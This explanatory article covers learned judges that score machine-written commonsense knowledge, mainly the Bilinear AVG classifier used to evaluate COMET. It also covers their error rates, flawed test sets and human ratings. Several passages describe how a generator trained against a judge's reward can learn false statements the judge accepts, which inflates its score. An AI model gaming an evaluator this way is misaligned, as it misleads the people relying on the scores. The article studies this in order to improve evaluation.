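# Learned classifiers as judges of machine-generated knowledge, and how outputs that fool them inflate the score

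## Machine-written knowledge and why it needs an automatic judge

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that marks another model's output as correct or incorrect. Researchers use one when the other model, called the generator, writes more statements than people can check. The generator's score is the share of its statements that the judge accepts. Because judges make mistakes, a generator will score higher than it should if its false statements are of a kind the judge accepts. The judge is now often a large language model, but researchers met this problem earlier, in a simpler form, with models that write commonsense statements.

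### Knowledge bases and their gaps

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of statements about ordinary life, stored so that a program can look them up. One example, ConceptNet, is a network of words and phrases joined by over 21 million labelled links (Speer, Chin and Havasi, *ConceptNet 5.5*, 2016). The labels come from a core set of 36 relations, such as IsA, UsedFor and Causes. Dictionaries supply most of the links, but much of the everyday knowledge comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered simple facts from the public, and from games that collect such facts from their players.

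Each link is a tuple, a statement made up of a subject, a relation and an object. "A dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail), and "a nap restores energy" becomes (take a nap, Causes, have energy).

ATOMIC, a second knowledge base, covers events and the people in them. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gave about 24,000 short event descriptions to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who wrote down what probably came before and after each event. This produced 877,000 tuples under nine relations. For the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the relation for X's intention leads to "PersonX wanted to be nice", and the relation for what others want next leads to "PersonY will compliment PersonX back".

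People wrote or approved most of this material, and it is fairly accurate but has many gaps. When Sap and colleagues matched ATOMIC's relations to ConceptNet's as best they could, the overlap in tuples never exceeded 7 per cent for any kind of relation, and only a quarter of ATOMIC's events appeared in ConceptNet. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) combined ATOMIC with a selected part of ConceptNet and much new material. Their collection of 1.33 million tuples still contained just under half of ConceptNet's commonsense tuples, and they concluded that no hand-built collection will ever cover enough.

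### Completing a tuple by machine

A generator fills the holes by writing new tuples. *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, a model of the same name. It starts from GPT, a language model already trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, and is trained further on tuples from ConceptNet or ATOMIC. In each training step, the model receives the subject and the relation and predicts the object word by word. Training minimizes the sum of −log P(word | all earlier words) over the words of the object only, so the loss is higher when the model gives the object's next word a low probability.

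Once the model is trained, a user can enter a subject and a relation that never occurred together in the training data, and the model completes the tuple, in the simplest case by choosing the most probable word at each step. Given "mango" and IsA, COMET produced "fruit", although the only training tuple about mangoes concerned their use in salsa. A random sample of its new tuples also contains (dust, AtLocation, fridge) and (finger, AtLocation, your finger), which a human annotator marked implausible.

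*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used the language model GPT-3 to write 6.46 million tuples in ATOMIC's style. Each cost about a tenth of a cent, compared with an estimated six cents for a tuple written by a person. But the machine-written tuples are not guaranteed to be true.

Holding back some human-written tuples and checking whether the generator reproduces them fails as a test, because most subjects and relations have many correct completions and the held-back set contains only a few. For "PersonX bakes bread", the human answers about what X needed to do first were to buy the ingredients, prepare the dough and turn on the oven. Sap and colleagues' model proposed, among other things, "go to the store", which is sensible but shares no two-word sequence with any of the human answers. BLEU, a score that counts short word sequences shared with the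 reference answers, therefore rates it near zero. Sap and colleagues call BLEU "a crude measure".

Some of the problem comes from differences in wording. For example, *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* (Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) gives the pair (fish, AtLocation, water) and (fish, AtLocation, in water), which state the same fact. Better text clean-up could reconcile those two, but it can't supply a correct answer that nobody thought to write down.

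BLEU can give very different scores to two generators that people find equally good. Hwang and colleagues gave several generators the same 5,000 subjects and relations, then collected BLEU scores and human ratings for the completions. Raters accepted 73.0 per cent of the completions from GPT-3, which had seen only a handful of examples, and 72.5 per cent of those from a COMET model based on the smaller GPT2-XL. On the version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.153 and COMET 0.248. COMET had trained on tuples from the same knowledge base as the reference answers and had presumably picked up their phrasing. BLEU did agree with the raters in placing GPT2-XL without any tuple training far behind the other two.

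### What human rating involves

Asking people is a better test, but it takes some organisation. Hwang and colleagues first paid workers to take a qualification test of six tuples, which 173 workers passed. The raters then saw each tuple with its relation turned into ordinary English and chose among four answers: always or often true, sometimes or likely true, farfetched or never true, and invalid. Either of the first two counted as accepting the tuple. Raters could also decline to judge an unfamiliar concept. Three people rated each tuple, and the majority decided whether it was accepted. Pay averaged 15 dollars an hour.

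Even then, the raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from the statements themselves. The collection includes unusual uses of objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and the raters rejected some of these as farfetched even though they are possible. When Sap and colleagues had raters check ATOMIC's human-written entries, the raters rejected about one in seven. In this field, calling a statement "true" mostly means that a small panel of ordinary people would accept it.

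Volume is the greater obstacle. Bosselut and colleagues collected 45,000 individual ratings for each model they tested on ATOMIC. West and colleagues paid 17 cents per rating task and used three raters per tuple. If a task holds five tuples, as it did for Hwang and colleagues, rating all 6.46 million machine-written tuples would cost roughly 660,000 dollars, about a hundred times what it cost to generate them. Each new version of the generator would need new ratings. A model that can judge the tuples at almost no cost is therefore attractive, and the same reasoning has spread well beyond commonsense knowledge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as a low-cost alternative to human raters across many tasks, with results usually summarized as the fraction of answers judged correct.

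### The judge's threshold and its two error rates

The judge in the COMET experiments was a classifier that Li, Taheri and colleagues had built for *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion* in 2016. It gives any tuple a score between 0 and 1, which its users read as the probability that the tuple is true. A demonstration page at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago lists some of its scores. "Drive fast" and "accident" get 0.99 when the relation is Causes and 0.16 when it is UsedFor. "Eat food" and "feel full" get 0.84 when the relation is Causes.

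To turn such numbers into verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold above which a statement counts as correct. Bosselut and colleagues chose 0.5. A higher threshold accepts fewer false statements but also rejects more true ones. A threshold of 0.9, for example, would have rejected the true statement about eating.

To see how a judge's errors affect the score, suppose a generator writes 100 statements, 60 of them true, and the judge marks them as follows.

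| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| False statements | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All statements | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is 66 per cent, and this is the figure that appears as the automatic score. The true positive rate, the share of true statements that the judge accepts, is 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of false statements that it accepts, is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. The three are tied together:

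acceptance rate = true positive rate × share of true statements + false positive rate × share of false statements

Here that is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. Lee and colleagues give the same relation in slightly different symbols and point out that an imperfect judge does not always inflate the score. With the rates in the table, the score is too high when fewer than 75 of the 100 statements are true and too low when more than 75 are, because the judge then rejects more true statements than it accepts false ones. If a judge accepts everything, the score is 100 per cent whatever the generator writes.

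### Adversarial outputs and where they come from

The classifier gave COMET's ConceptNet output a score of 95.25 per cent, against 91.7 per cent from human raters, and Bosselut and colleagues acknowledged that "adversarial generations" could explain the high score. An adversarial output is one that the judge accepts because of an error in the judge, not because the output is correct. All 12 accepted false statements in the table fit this definition. The term usually suggests an attacker who alters an input until a classifier errs, but a generator can produce adversarial outputs without aiming to deceive.

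Outputs that fool the judge can arise by accident when the generator and the judge make the same mistakes. COMET learned from ConceptNet tuples that Li and colleagues had prepared, and the judge that scored it had learned from a larger set of the same kind. Suppose that many of these tuples place household items in the fridge. A generator that has learned this pattern may then write that dust is found in the fridge, and a judge that has learned it too may accept the claim. COMET could fool the judge only by accident, because it was trained to reproduce the objects in ConceptNet's tuples and its training never used the judge.

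A researcher can instead use the judge for selection, letting the generator write freely and keeping only the statements the judge accepts, as West and colleagues did with a judge of their own. This often helps. In the table, it leaves 66 statements, of which 54 are true, so the share of true statements rises from 60 to 82 per cent. But the 12 false statements that remain are the ones this judge cannot detect. If the same judge scores the filtered set, it will accept every statement and the score will be 100 per cent, even though nearly one-fifth of the set is false. West and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate the filtered statements.

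Training against the judge uses its verdict as the reward, which changes the generator. Each round makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of statement the judge accepted, whether they were true or exploited a weakness in the judge. Training can therefore make the generator produce a kind of false statement it hardly ever wrote before, if the judge accepts that kind, whereas selection can only pick from what the generator would have written anyway.

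A higher score does not always mean that a generator writes more true statements. Two new generators might both reach an acceptance rate of 78 per cent with the judge from the example, up from 66. The first writes 80 true statements in 100, and the judge accepts 72 of these and 6 of the 20 false ones. The second still writes only 60 true statements in 100, of which the judge accepts 54, but its 40 false ones are of a kind that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, which adds another 24. Both generators get the same score, although only the first has improved.

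According to the formula, a higher acceptance rate means more true statements if the judge accepts true statements more often than false ones and both rates stay the same from one generator to the next. In practice, the rates can vary greatly between generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a comparison of two models in biology in which the judge accepted one model's wrong answers about as often as its right ones, but accepted the other model's right and wrong answers at very different rates. Several statistical methods for estimating which model was more accurate picked the wrong one with confidence.

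## How the ConceptNet classifier turns a statement into a probability

Bilinear AVG, the classifier that scored COMET's ConceptNet output, is a small model with a short formula. Li and colleagues designed it for tuples that nobody had yet entered in ConceptNet. Most earlier programs for completing knowledge bases could only link entries from a fixed list, such as the people and places in the database Freebase. ConceptNet's entries are free phrases, so a new tuple may well contain a phrase that is missing from the training data. Bilinear AVG therefore represents a phrase by combining its words, and it can score any tuple whose words are all in its vocabulary.

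### From words to a probability

Each word has a vector, a list of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. To get the starting values, Li and colleagues took the Open Mind Common Sense sentences behind their training tuples and wrote the relation's name into each one, as in "The effect of soak in a hotspring CAUSES get pruny skin". They then ran word2vec, a standard program for learning word vectors, on these sentences. The resulting vectors suited the task better than GloVe, a widely used set based on 840 billion words of web text. A simple method based only on the similarity between subject and object correctly classified about 73 per cent of development tuples with the new vectors and 68 per cent with GloVe.

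Bilinear AVG scores a tuple in four steps:

1. It averages the vectors of the subject's words to get v1, and those of the object's words to get v2.
2. It turns each average into a shorter vector, u = tanh(Wv + b). The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every phrase, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.
3. It computes score = u1ᵀ M_R u2, where M_R is a matrix that belongs to the relation R.
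4. It converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−score). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and large positive or negative scores come close to 1 or 0.

u1 and u2 each have 150 numbers, so M_R has 150 rows and 150 columns. Step 3 multiplies every number in u1 by every number in u2, weights each product by the matching entry of M_R, and adds up the results. Without the shortening in step 2, each relation would need a matrix of 40,000 entries instead of 22,500, which would train more slowly and need more data.

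A toy example with invented values and two numbers per word shows the arithmetic. The tuple is (drink coffee, Causes, stay awake), W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and b is (0.1, 0).

| | drink coffee | stay awake |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 1.0) | (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0) |
| Average, v | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Wv + b | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| u = tanh(Wv + b) | (0.76, 0.29) | (0.60, 0.60) |

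Suppose the matrix for Causes has the rows (0, 4) and (−3, 2). Multiplying it by the object's u gives (2.40, −0.60). The dot product of this vector with the subject's u is 0.76 × 2.40 + 0.29 × (−0.60) = 1.65, which the sigmoid turns into 0.84. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts the tuple.

If the subject and object are swapped, the same matrix gives a score of −0.32 and a probability of 0.42, so the classifier rejects the claim that staying awake causes people to drink coffee. A different relation uses a different matrix but the same phrase vectors. If the matrix for IsA has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the original pair gets a score of −0.63 and a probability of 0.35.

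The real model behaves the same way. On the Toyota institute's demonstration page, "gift" and "birthday party" get 0.94 under AtLocation, 0.80 under UsedFor and 0.44 under IsA. The last score is below 0.5 but still oddly high for the statement that a gift is a birthday party. This may be because training pulls every M_R towards the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M_R were the identity matrix, step 3 would only measure how well the two phrase vectors match, so phrases on the same topic may score higher whatever the relation.

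### Training on swapped tuples

ConceptNet supplied true tuples only. A model that sees nothing else in training can get every example right by accepting everything, so it also needs negative examples, which are statements with the label "false". Li and colleagues made them by swapping. For each true tuple, their program replaces the subject with the subject of another tuple, and then does the same separately for the relation and the object. From (take a nap, Causes, have energy) and (lawn mower, AtLocation, garage), it could make:

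- (lawn mower, Causes, have energy)
- (take a nap, AtLocation, have energy)
- (take a nap, Causes, garage)

Nobody checks that the new tuples are false.

The program makes 20 passes through the training tuples in batches of 200, adding 600 swapped tuples to each batch. For every tuple it computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a true tuple and −log(1 − p) for a swapped one, where p is the model's probability that the tuple is true. The coffee tuple, with p = 0.84, adds 0.17 to the loss if its label is "true" and 1.83 if it is "false". The program then adjusts the word vectors, W, b and the relation matrices to reduce the total loss.

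After this training, p estimates the probability that a tuple came from ConceptNet rather than from a random swap, given three swaps for every ConceptNet tuple. This is not quite the probability that the statement is true. If a tuple made up the same fraction of ConceptNet's tuples as of the swaps, a perfectly trained model would give it 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. On a set with equal numbers of true and swapped tuples, the best threshold for that model would be 0.25, not 0.5. A real model only approximates this, so its best threshold has to come from data.

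Random swaps produce a lot of nonsense, so Li and colleagues also tried more difficult negative examples. For each component, the program searched the batch for the replacement that the current model scored highest. With these examples, accuracy on development data fell from 90 to 86 per cent for Bilinear AVG, and from around 90 per cent to between 56 and 65 for three related models, where guessing would give 50. For one of those three, the search also lengthened a single pass through the data from two minutes to almost eleven hours. An even mixture of random and highest-scoring swaps left Bilinear AVG at 90 per cent, with no improvement to justify the longer training time.

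Li and colleagues suspect that the highest-scoring swaps were often true, because ConceptNet's facts are so general. In (dog, HasA, tail), for example, the most convincing replacement for "dog" might be "cat". The program would then label the true statement "a cat has a tail" false and train the model to reject it. Li and colleagues did not count how often this happened, but it would explain why the harder examples hurt the model so much.

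Random swaps carry the same risk to a smaller degree. Safavi and Koutra, in *Generating Negative Commonsense Knowledge*, put the share of random swaps that are false at 90 per cent. In a later rating by the same group, people judged about 75 per cent of random swaps "never true". So some of the classifier's training labels are wrong even with the method that worked best.

The difficulty persists in newer work on knowledge graphs, the family of databases that includes ConceptNet. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) notes that methods which prefer high-ranking candidates can still pick true statements as negatives. Random replacement remains the most common choice, according to *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2025). *PyKEEN-NSX* (2026) shows that it can still outperform an alternative, in a comparison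 that scored models on how highly they ranked the correct entry, with 1 as the best score. Random replacement led to 0.686, while a method that favoured entries already seen with the same relation led to 0.370.

### How the model reached 92.5 per cent

ConceptNet attaches a confidence score to each tuple, and Li and colleagues sorted the Open Mind Common Sense tuples by it. The 1,200 highest-scoring tuples became the true half of the test set. The next 1,200 went into two development sets of 600 each, and 100,000 of the remaining tuples became the training data. For every true tuple in the test and development sets, they added a false one, made by replacing its subject, relation or object, each in a third of cases. The test set therefore has 2,400 tuples, half of them false by construction. *NegatER* (Safavi, Zhu and Koutra, 2020) reproduces some of the false tuples, including (tickle, HasSubevent,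 supermarket) and (closet, UsedFor, play baseball).

The researchers used one development set to choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy and the other to choose the model's settings. They then measured the share of test tuples that each method classified correctly. Besides Bilinear AVG, they tested versions that replaced the averaging with an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, and versions that replaced the relation matrices with a more flexible neural network. They used three simple methods as baselines.

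| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Similarity of subject and object, ignoring the relation | 74.2 |
| Number of similar training tuples | 79.0 |
| Similarity to the closest training tuple | 83.5 |
| LSTM with flexible network | 89.2 |
| LSTM with relation matrices | 90.7 |
| Averaging with relation matrices (Bilinear AVG) | 91.7 |
| Averaging with flexible network | 92.0 |
| Bilinear AVG with more training data | 92.5 |

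A method that ignores the relation still scores 74.2 per cent. Two-thirds of the swaps replace the subject or the object, and the new phrase is usually unrelated to the one it replaces, so a method can catch many false tuples just by detecting that the subject and object don't belong together.

The flexible network with averaging had a test accuracy 0.3 percentage points higher than Bilinear AVG, a difference of about seven tuples. Li and colleagues still preferred Bilinear AVG because it seemed to score new tuples better in early, informal trials. They suspect that its more restricted form copes better with noisy input.

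They then enlarged the training set to 300,000 tuples and doubled it by adding conjugated forms. For example, it now included both (soak in a hotspring, Causes, get pruny skin) and (soaking in a hotspring, Causes, getting pruny skin). Accuracy rose from 91.7 to 92.5 per cent, or about 19 more correct answers out of 2,400. They released this version, which was later used to score COMET.

Bosselut and colleagues cite the model's 92.5 per cent accuracy as a sign that it is a "strong proxy" for correctness. But that accuracy was measured with a threshold tuned on development data, and they used 0.5. The difference may be small. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) found that 0.5 was often close to the best threshold for a later judge of commonsense statements, but that judge had its own training data, so the same may not hold for Bilinear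 AVG.

The human accuracy figure, about 95 per cent, comes from one native English speaker who classified 100 tuples from a development set. With a sample that small, the margin of error runs from roughly 89 to 98 per cent, so the result can't show whether the model is less accurate than a person on this task. Jastrzębski and colleagues later found that many test tuples are minor rewordings of training tuples, which gave the model help that the annotator lacked.

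### What averaging discards

Bilinear AVG represents a phrase by the average of its word vectors, which doesn't depend on word order. It therefore gives (house boat, IsA, building) and (boat house, IsA, building) the same probability. A boat house is a building that holds boats, but a house boat is a boat that people live on, so the model gets one of the two statements wrong at any threshold.

Longer phrases can lose the difference between who acts and who is acted upon. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) gives the example of "dog chased human" and "human chased dog", which have the same average. If two tuples have these phrases as their subjects, and both have the same relation and the object "human run away", the model gives them the same score. The model keeps the order of subject and object, as the coffee example showed, because each has its own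 place in the formula, but it loses the order of words inside each phrase.

A generator could therefore scramble the words of every phrase it writes without changing its score. Nothing suggests that COMET did this, but a Bilinear AVG score would not reveal it.

On the test set, models that averaged word vectors, and so ignored word order, did slightly better than models with an LSTM, which had access to the order. Li and colleagues suggest that order may seldom matter because ConceptNet phrases are short, with an average of 2.3 words in the training tuples. The LSTM models were also slower to train and more sensitive to their settings, so the researchers may not have found the best ones.

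The test's design may be another reason. Its false tuples are made by swapping whole phrases, so each phrase keeps its normal word order. A pair like "house boat" and "boat house" could appear only by chance, so a model gains almost nothing from telling them apart. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (2016), which studies longer texts, found nearly equal average scores for models that use word order (76.3) and models that ignore it (76.6). It also leaves open whether order rarely matters or the available tests fail to measure it.

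### How people rated the model's favourite new tuples

Since the model's purpose was to find new knowledge, Li and colleagues also checked it on two sets of tuples that were not in ConceptNet. They made the first by randomly changing one component of existing ConceptNet tuples. For the second, they searched Wikipedia for pairs of phrases that occur in the same sentence and have the grammatical form typical of a relation. They drew 3,000 tuples from each set, ranked them with the 91.7 per cent version of the model, and gave the top 100 to a native English speaker.

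The annotator rated each tuple 0 if it made no sense, 1 if it was not true, 2 if it was a matter of opinion or unknown, 3 if it was sometimes true, and 4 if it was generally true. Two samples of existing ConceptNet tuples and the 100 altered tuples that most resembled a training tuple served as comparisons.

| Tuples | Average rating |
|---|---|
| ConceptNet, high confidence | 3.68 |
| ConceptNet, medium confidence | 3.14 |
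| Altered ConceptNet tuples, top 100 by Bilinear AVG | 3.20 |
| Altered ConceptNet tuples, top 100 by similarity | 2.74 |
| Wikipedia tuples, top 100 by Bilinear AVG | 2.78 |

The altered ConceptNet tuples that the model scored highest were about as good as ConceptNet's own medium-confidence entries. This is better evidence than the test accuracy that the model can recognise new true statements, because a person checked each tuple. But the check covers only the top-scoring thirtieth of the candidates and depends on a single rater. Anyone who accepts every statement scoring above 0.5 relies on the model across a much wider range of scores.

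Ratings for the Wikipedia tuples were lower, which Li and colleagues attributed to noisier text. An average of 2.78 also doesn't show how many statements were bad. It could come from 100 statements, nearly all of them sometimes true, or from about 70 that are generally true and 30 that make no sense.

Some of the published scores are plainly too high. The model gave 0.72 to (bus, CapableOf, low cost) and 0.63 to (bus, CapableOf, train service). It also gave 0.77 to (school, HasProperty, high), which came from a sentence that mentions a high school. All three tuples would pass a threshold of 0.5, although each states the wrong relation between words that do belong together.

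Jastrzębski and colleagues later repeated the Wikipedia check with two students as raters. The model's top 100 tuples averaged only 2.04, lower than in the earlier check, even though the model's scores for them were probably more extreme because they came from the full set of 1.7 million candidates instead of a sample of 3,000. The two averages are hard to compare directly because the raters were different and the later paper describes its scale once as 0 to 4 and once as 1 to 5.

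## What the classifier's test accuracy leaves out

Bilinear AVG reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on a test whose false tuples were made by random swaps and whose true tuples have ConceptNet's highest confidence scores. By contrast, a generator's false statements are usually plausible, and its true ones may be unlike anything in the training data.

The acceptance rate depends on how often the judge accepts the generator's own true and false statements, but the test measures these rates on other material. Suppose a judge accepts 92.5 per cent of the true test tuples and 7.5 per cent of the swaps, for an accuracy of 92.5 per cent. If it accepts the generator's true statements at the same rate but also accepts half of the false ones, its accuracy on an equal mix of the two is only about 71 per cent. The judge may also reject true statements because they are unfamiliar, which would lower its accuracy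 further but reduce the generator's score rather than inflate it.

### Absurd errors and plausible ones

Many false tuples made by random swaps contain the wrong kind of thing. In (tickle, HasSubevent, supermarket), for example, the object is a place when it should be an event. Classifiers are good at recognising kinds of things, according to *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025), so these tuples make a test easier. A generator built on a language model seldom makes such mistakes. COMET's (dust, AtLocation, fridge) at least names a place where something could be. Safavi and colleagues give examples of false statements that stay on one topic, such as (zoo keeper, AtLocation, jungle) and (make coffee, HasSubevent, buy tea).

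For *CoDEx* (2020), a collection of encyclopedic facts, Safavi and Koutra measured how much the choice of false tuples affects a classifier's accuracy. They trained five classifiers and tested each on two sets of facts. Accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent when a random object replaced the true one, 92 to 93 per cent when the replacement was an object that often occurs in the database, and 80 to 84 per cent on plausible false tuples, which people had checked.

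To find plausible false tuples, Safavi and Koutra had the classifiers rank possible objects for a given subject and relation. They kept objects of the right type that ranked in a classifier's top ten and formed a tuple missing from the database. They then read these tuples and picked out the false ones. One lists Vatican City as a member of UNESCO, but the city is a UNESCO World Heritage Site, not a member state.

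A generator's mistakes probably look much like these, because a model chose each object as a likely completion. But since the objects came from the same classifiers' top guesses, the method itself causes some of the drop in accuracy. The classifiers also differ from Bilinear AVG, and the facts are not common sense, so the drop may be a different size for Bilinear AVG on commonsense facts.

The ConceptNet test has since become too easy to distinguish between good classifiers. Safavi and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, on the same tuples, and it slightly exceeded the estimated human accuracy of 95 per cent. They then built a harder test from the 3 per cent of tuples with a negated relation, such as NotIsA. Removing the "Not" produces a false statement that someone thought worth denying. For example, the training data contains (dog, NotDesires,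 be with cat), which would become the claim that a dog desires to be with a cat. The test would label this claim false, although it may be true of some dogs.

Newer tests can use errors that machines have made. *AgentKGV* (2026), a study of fact verification, includes 114 false tuples that software produced while building a Korean business database from documents. People labelled every tuple in that set.

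### Test tuples that repeat the training data

The true half of the ConceptNet test has a different weakness. For each test tuple they examined, Jastrzębski and colleagues retrieved the five closest of the 100,000 training tuples, and annotators decided how the nearest match was related to it. They did the same for a random selection of ConceptNet tuples and for 300 of Bilinear AVG's 10,000 highest-scoring Wikipedia candidates.

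| Closest match in the training data | Test set (%) | Random ConceptNet tuples (%) | Wikipedia candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation and minor rewording | 65 | 21 | 14 |
| Different relation and minor rewording | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Same relation and related word | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Different relation and related word | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| No directly related tuple | 2 | 29 | 44 |

The columns don't add up to 100, apparently because the researchers set aside false tuples and those that did not express common sense.

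Rewordings make up 87 per cent of the test column. For instance, the test contains (egg, IsA, food), while the training data contains (egg, IsA, type of food). A rewording can also use a different relation, as when (window, MadeOf, glass) matches (window, HasProperty, make of glass). The annotators were fairly strict about what counted as related. They put (cat, CapableOf, corner mouse) in the last category even though the training data says that a cat can kill a mouse. They saw only five neighbours per tuple, so they may have missed some rewordings.

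Li and colleagues chose high-confidence tuples for the test because these are more likely to be true. But ConceptNet's confidence in a fact probably rises when several people enter it, and they will word it in different ways. Choosing these tuples gave the test clean labels, but it may also have filled the test with rewordings of facts in the training data. Random ConceptNet tuples repeat the training data less but contain more errors, and Jastrzębski and colleagues did not resolve that trade-off.

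Bilinear AVG gives high scores to tuples far from its training data. In the Wikipedia column, 44 per cent of its highest-scoring tuples had no directly related training tuple, compared with 2 per cent in the test set. The test accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of how reliable those scores are.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar tuples

To study novelty on a larger scale, Jastrzębski and colleagues needed an automatic measure. They defined the distance between two tuples a and b as

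d(a, b) = ‖subject(a) − subject(b)‖ + ‖object(a) − object(b)‖

Each phrase is represented by the average of its word vectors, and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between two averages. A tuple's novelty is its distance from the closest training tuple.

The formula leaves out the relation, so it puts (egg, IsA, food) at distance zero from (egg, UsedFor, food), which is also in the training data. The measure's correlation with the annotators' novelty categories was between 0.22 and 0.47, so it accounts for only 5 to 22 per cent of the variation in their judgements. It does worst on rare words and long phrases but can detect simple changes such as a different verb ending.

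The researchers used it to divide the test set into thirds and compared three classifiers. The first was Li and colleagues' flexible neural network with averaged word vectors. The second, called Factorized, adds scores for three matches: subject with object, relation with subject, and relation with object. The third, Prototypical, leaves out the match between subject and object, so it measures only how well each phrase suits the relation.

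They reported F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of accepted statements that are true. F1 equals 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate) and has a maximum of 1.

| Part of the test set | Neural network | Factorized | Prototypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tuples | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.794 |
| Least novel third | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0.911 |
| Middle third | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.839 |
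| Most novel third | 0.720 | 0.821 | 0.574 |

All three models do worse on novel tuples, but F1 probably makes the decline look larger than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, similarity to the closest training tuple was enough to classify 83.5 per cent of the test correctly. The least novel third is therefore likely to contain mostly true tuples and the most novel third mostly false ones, and F1 depends on the proportion of true tuples. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of true tuples and 10 per cent of false ones has an F1 of 0.94 when 90 per cent of the tuples are true and 0.78 when only 20 per cent are, although it is equally reliable in both cases.

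Comparing models within the same third avoids this problem. The neural network and Factorized are nearly tied on the full test, yet Factorized leads by 0.10 on the most novel tuples. Jastrzębski and colleagues suspect that the neural network fits the training data too closely. But when they draw the test tuples from ConceptNet at random, the lead almost disappears. On the most novel third, the neural network then scores 0.725 and Factorized scores 0.731.

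Bilinear AVG was not part of this comparison, so there are no matching figures for the judge that scored COMET.

### Test scores and the quality of new tuples

If the benchmark measured the ability to recognise new knowledge, the models that did best on it should also pick the best new tuples. Jastrzębski and colleagues had each model rank 1.7 million candidates from Wikipedia, and two students rated the top 100. The average ratings were 2.61 for Factorized, 2.55 for Prototypical, 2.50 for the neural network and 2.04 for Bilinear AVG. Prototypical had scored almost 0.10 below the neural network on the benchmark but did no worse here. Bilinear AVG did worst, although it had classified over 90 per cent of the benchmark correctly.

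The paper describes its rating scale in two ways, which leaves the order of the models clear but makes their average ratings ambiguous. An average of 2.61 falls between "opinion or unknown" and "sometimes true" if the five answers are scored from 0 to 4, but between "not true" and "opinion or unknown" if they are scored from 1 to 5.

When the students rated the top 100 tuples from each third of the Wikipedia candidates, quality again fell with novelty. From the least to the most novel third, the average rating dropped from 2.47 to 1.41 for the neural network, from 2.33 to 1.63 for Prototypical and from 2.58 to 2.26 for Factorized. Human ratings avoid the problem with F1, though the most novel third may also have contained fewer true statements to find.

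A classifier with no ConceptNet training at all provides another comparison. Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, turned each tuple into a sentence, such as "You are likely to find a ferret in the pet store". They hid the object and had BERT estimate its probability, first with the subject visible and then with the subject hidden too. The score is

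λ log P(object | subject, relation) − log P(object | relation)

With λ = 1, the score measures how much more likely the object becomes once the subject is known. The researchers averaged this with the same measure for the subject. They tried four ways of writing the sentence, from joining the words ("ferret at location pet store") to having a second language model choose the most natural version.

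| How the sentence was written | F1 on the ConceptNet test | Average rating of top 100 Wikipedia tuples |
|---|---|---|
| Words joined together | 0.688 | 2.95 |
| Fixed template | 0.722 | 2.98 |
| Template with grammar rules | 0.744 | 2.56 |
| Most natural version | 0.788 | 3.00 |

All four did worse on the benchmark than the neural network and Factorized, but the best version's new tuples averaged 3.00. Feldman and colleagues compared this with the earlier 2.50 to 2.61 and took it as a sign that a model not trained on one particular knowledge base may generalize better.

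The comparison has several weaknesses. Different people did the ratings, and the two new raters agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Feldman and colleagues also tried ten values of λ and used the ratings to choose one, which favours their method. They chose the top 100 from 3,000 candidates instead of 1.7 million. When Li and colleagues had done the same with Bilinear AVG, the average was 2.78, so the advantage may be small.

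The results within the table are easier to compare because they used the same candidates and procedure. Joining the words together gave the lowest F1, but its average rating was within the margin of error of the highest. Adding grammar rules to the template raised F1 but lowered the average rating.

Current language models show a similar gap between commonsense test scores and performance on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) scored 23 models on four commonsense tests and eight tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge. After they accounted for model size and general ability, the commonsense scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the tasks, mainly one about false beliefs and one about physical events. Revised versions of the tests, meant to fix known flaws, predicted performance no better. Some tasks had only a few dozen questions,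 so the study could have missed a weak link.

### Human labels in place of random swaps

A more direct remedy is to have people label realistic candidates. For *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021), Fang, Wang and colleagues combined part of ConceptNet with ATOMIC and two other collections. They took new candidates from ASER, a large network of events that software had extracted from text. Five workers judged whether each candidate was plausible. The researchers kept the 31,731 on which at least four agreed, and about half of these were labeled plausible.

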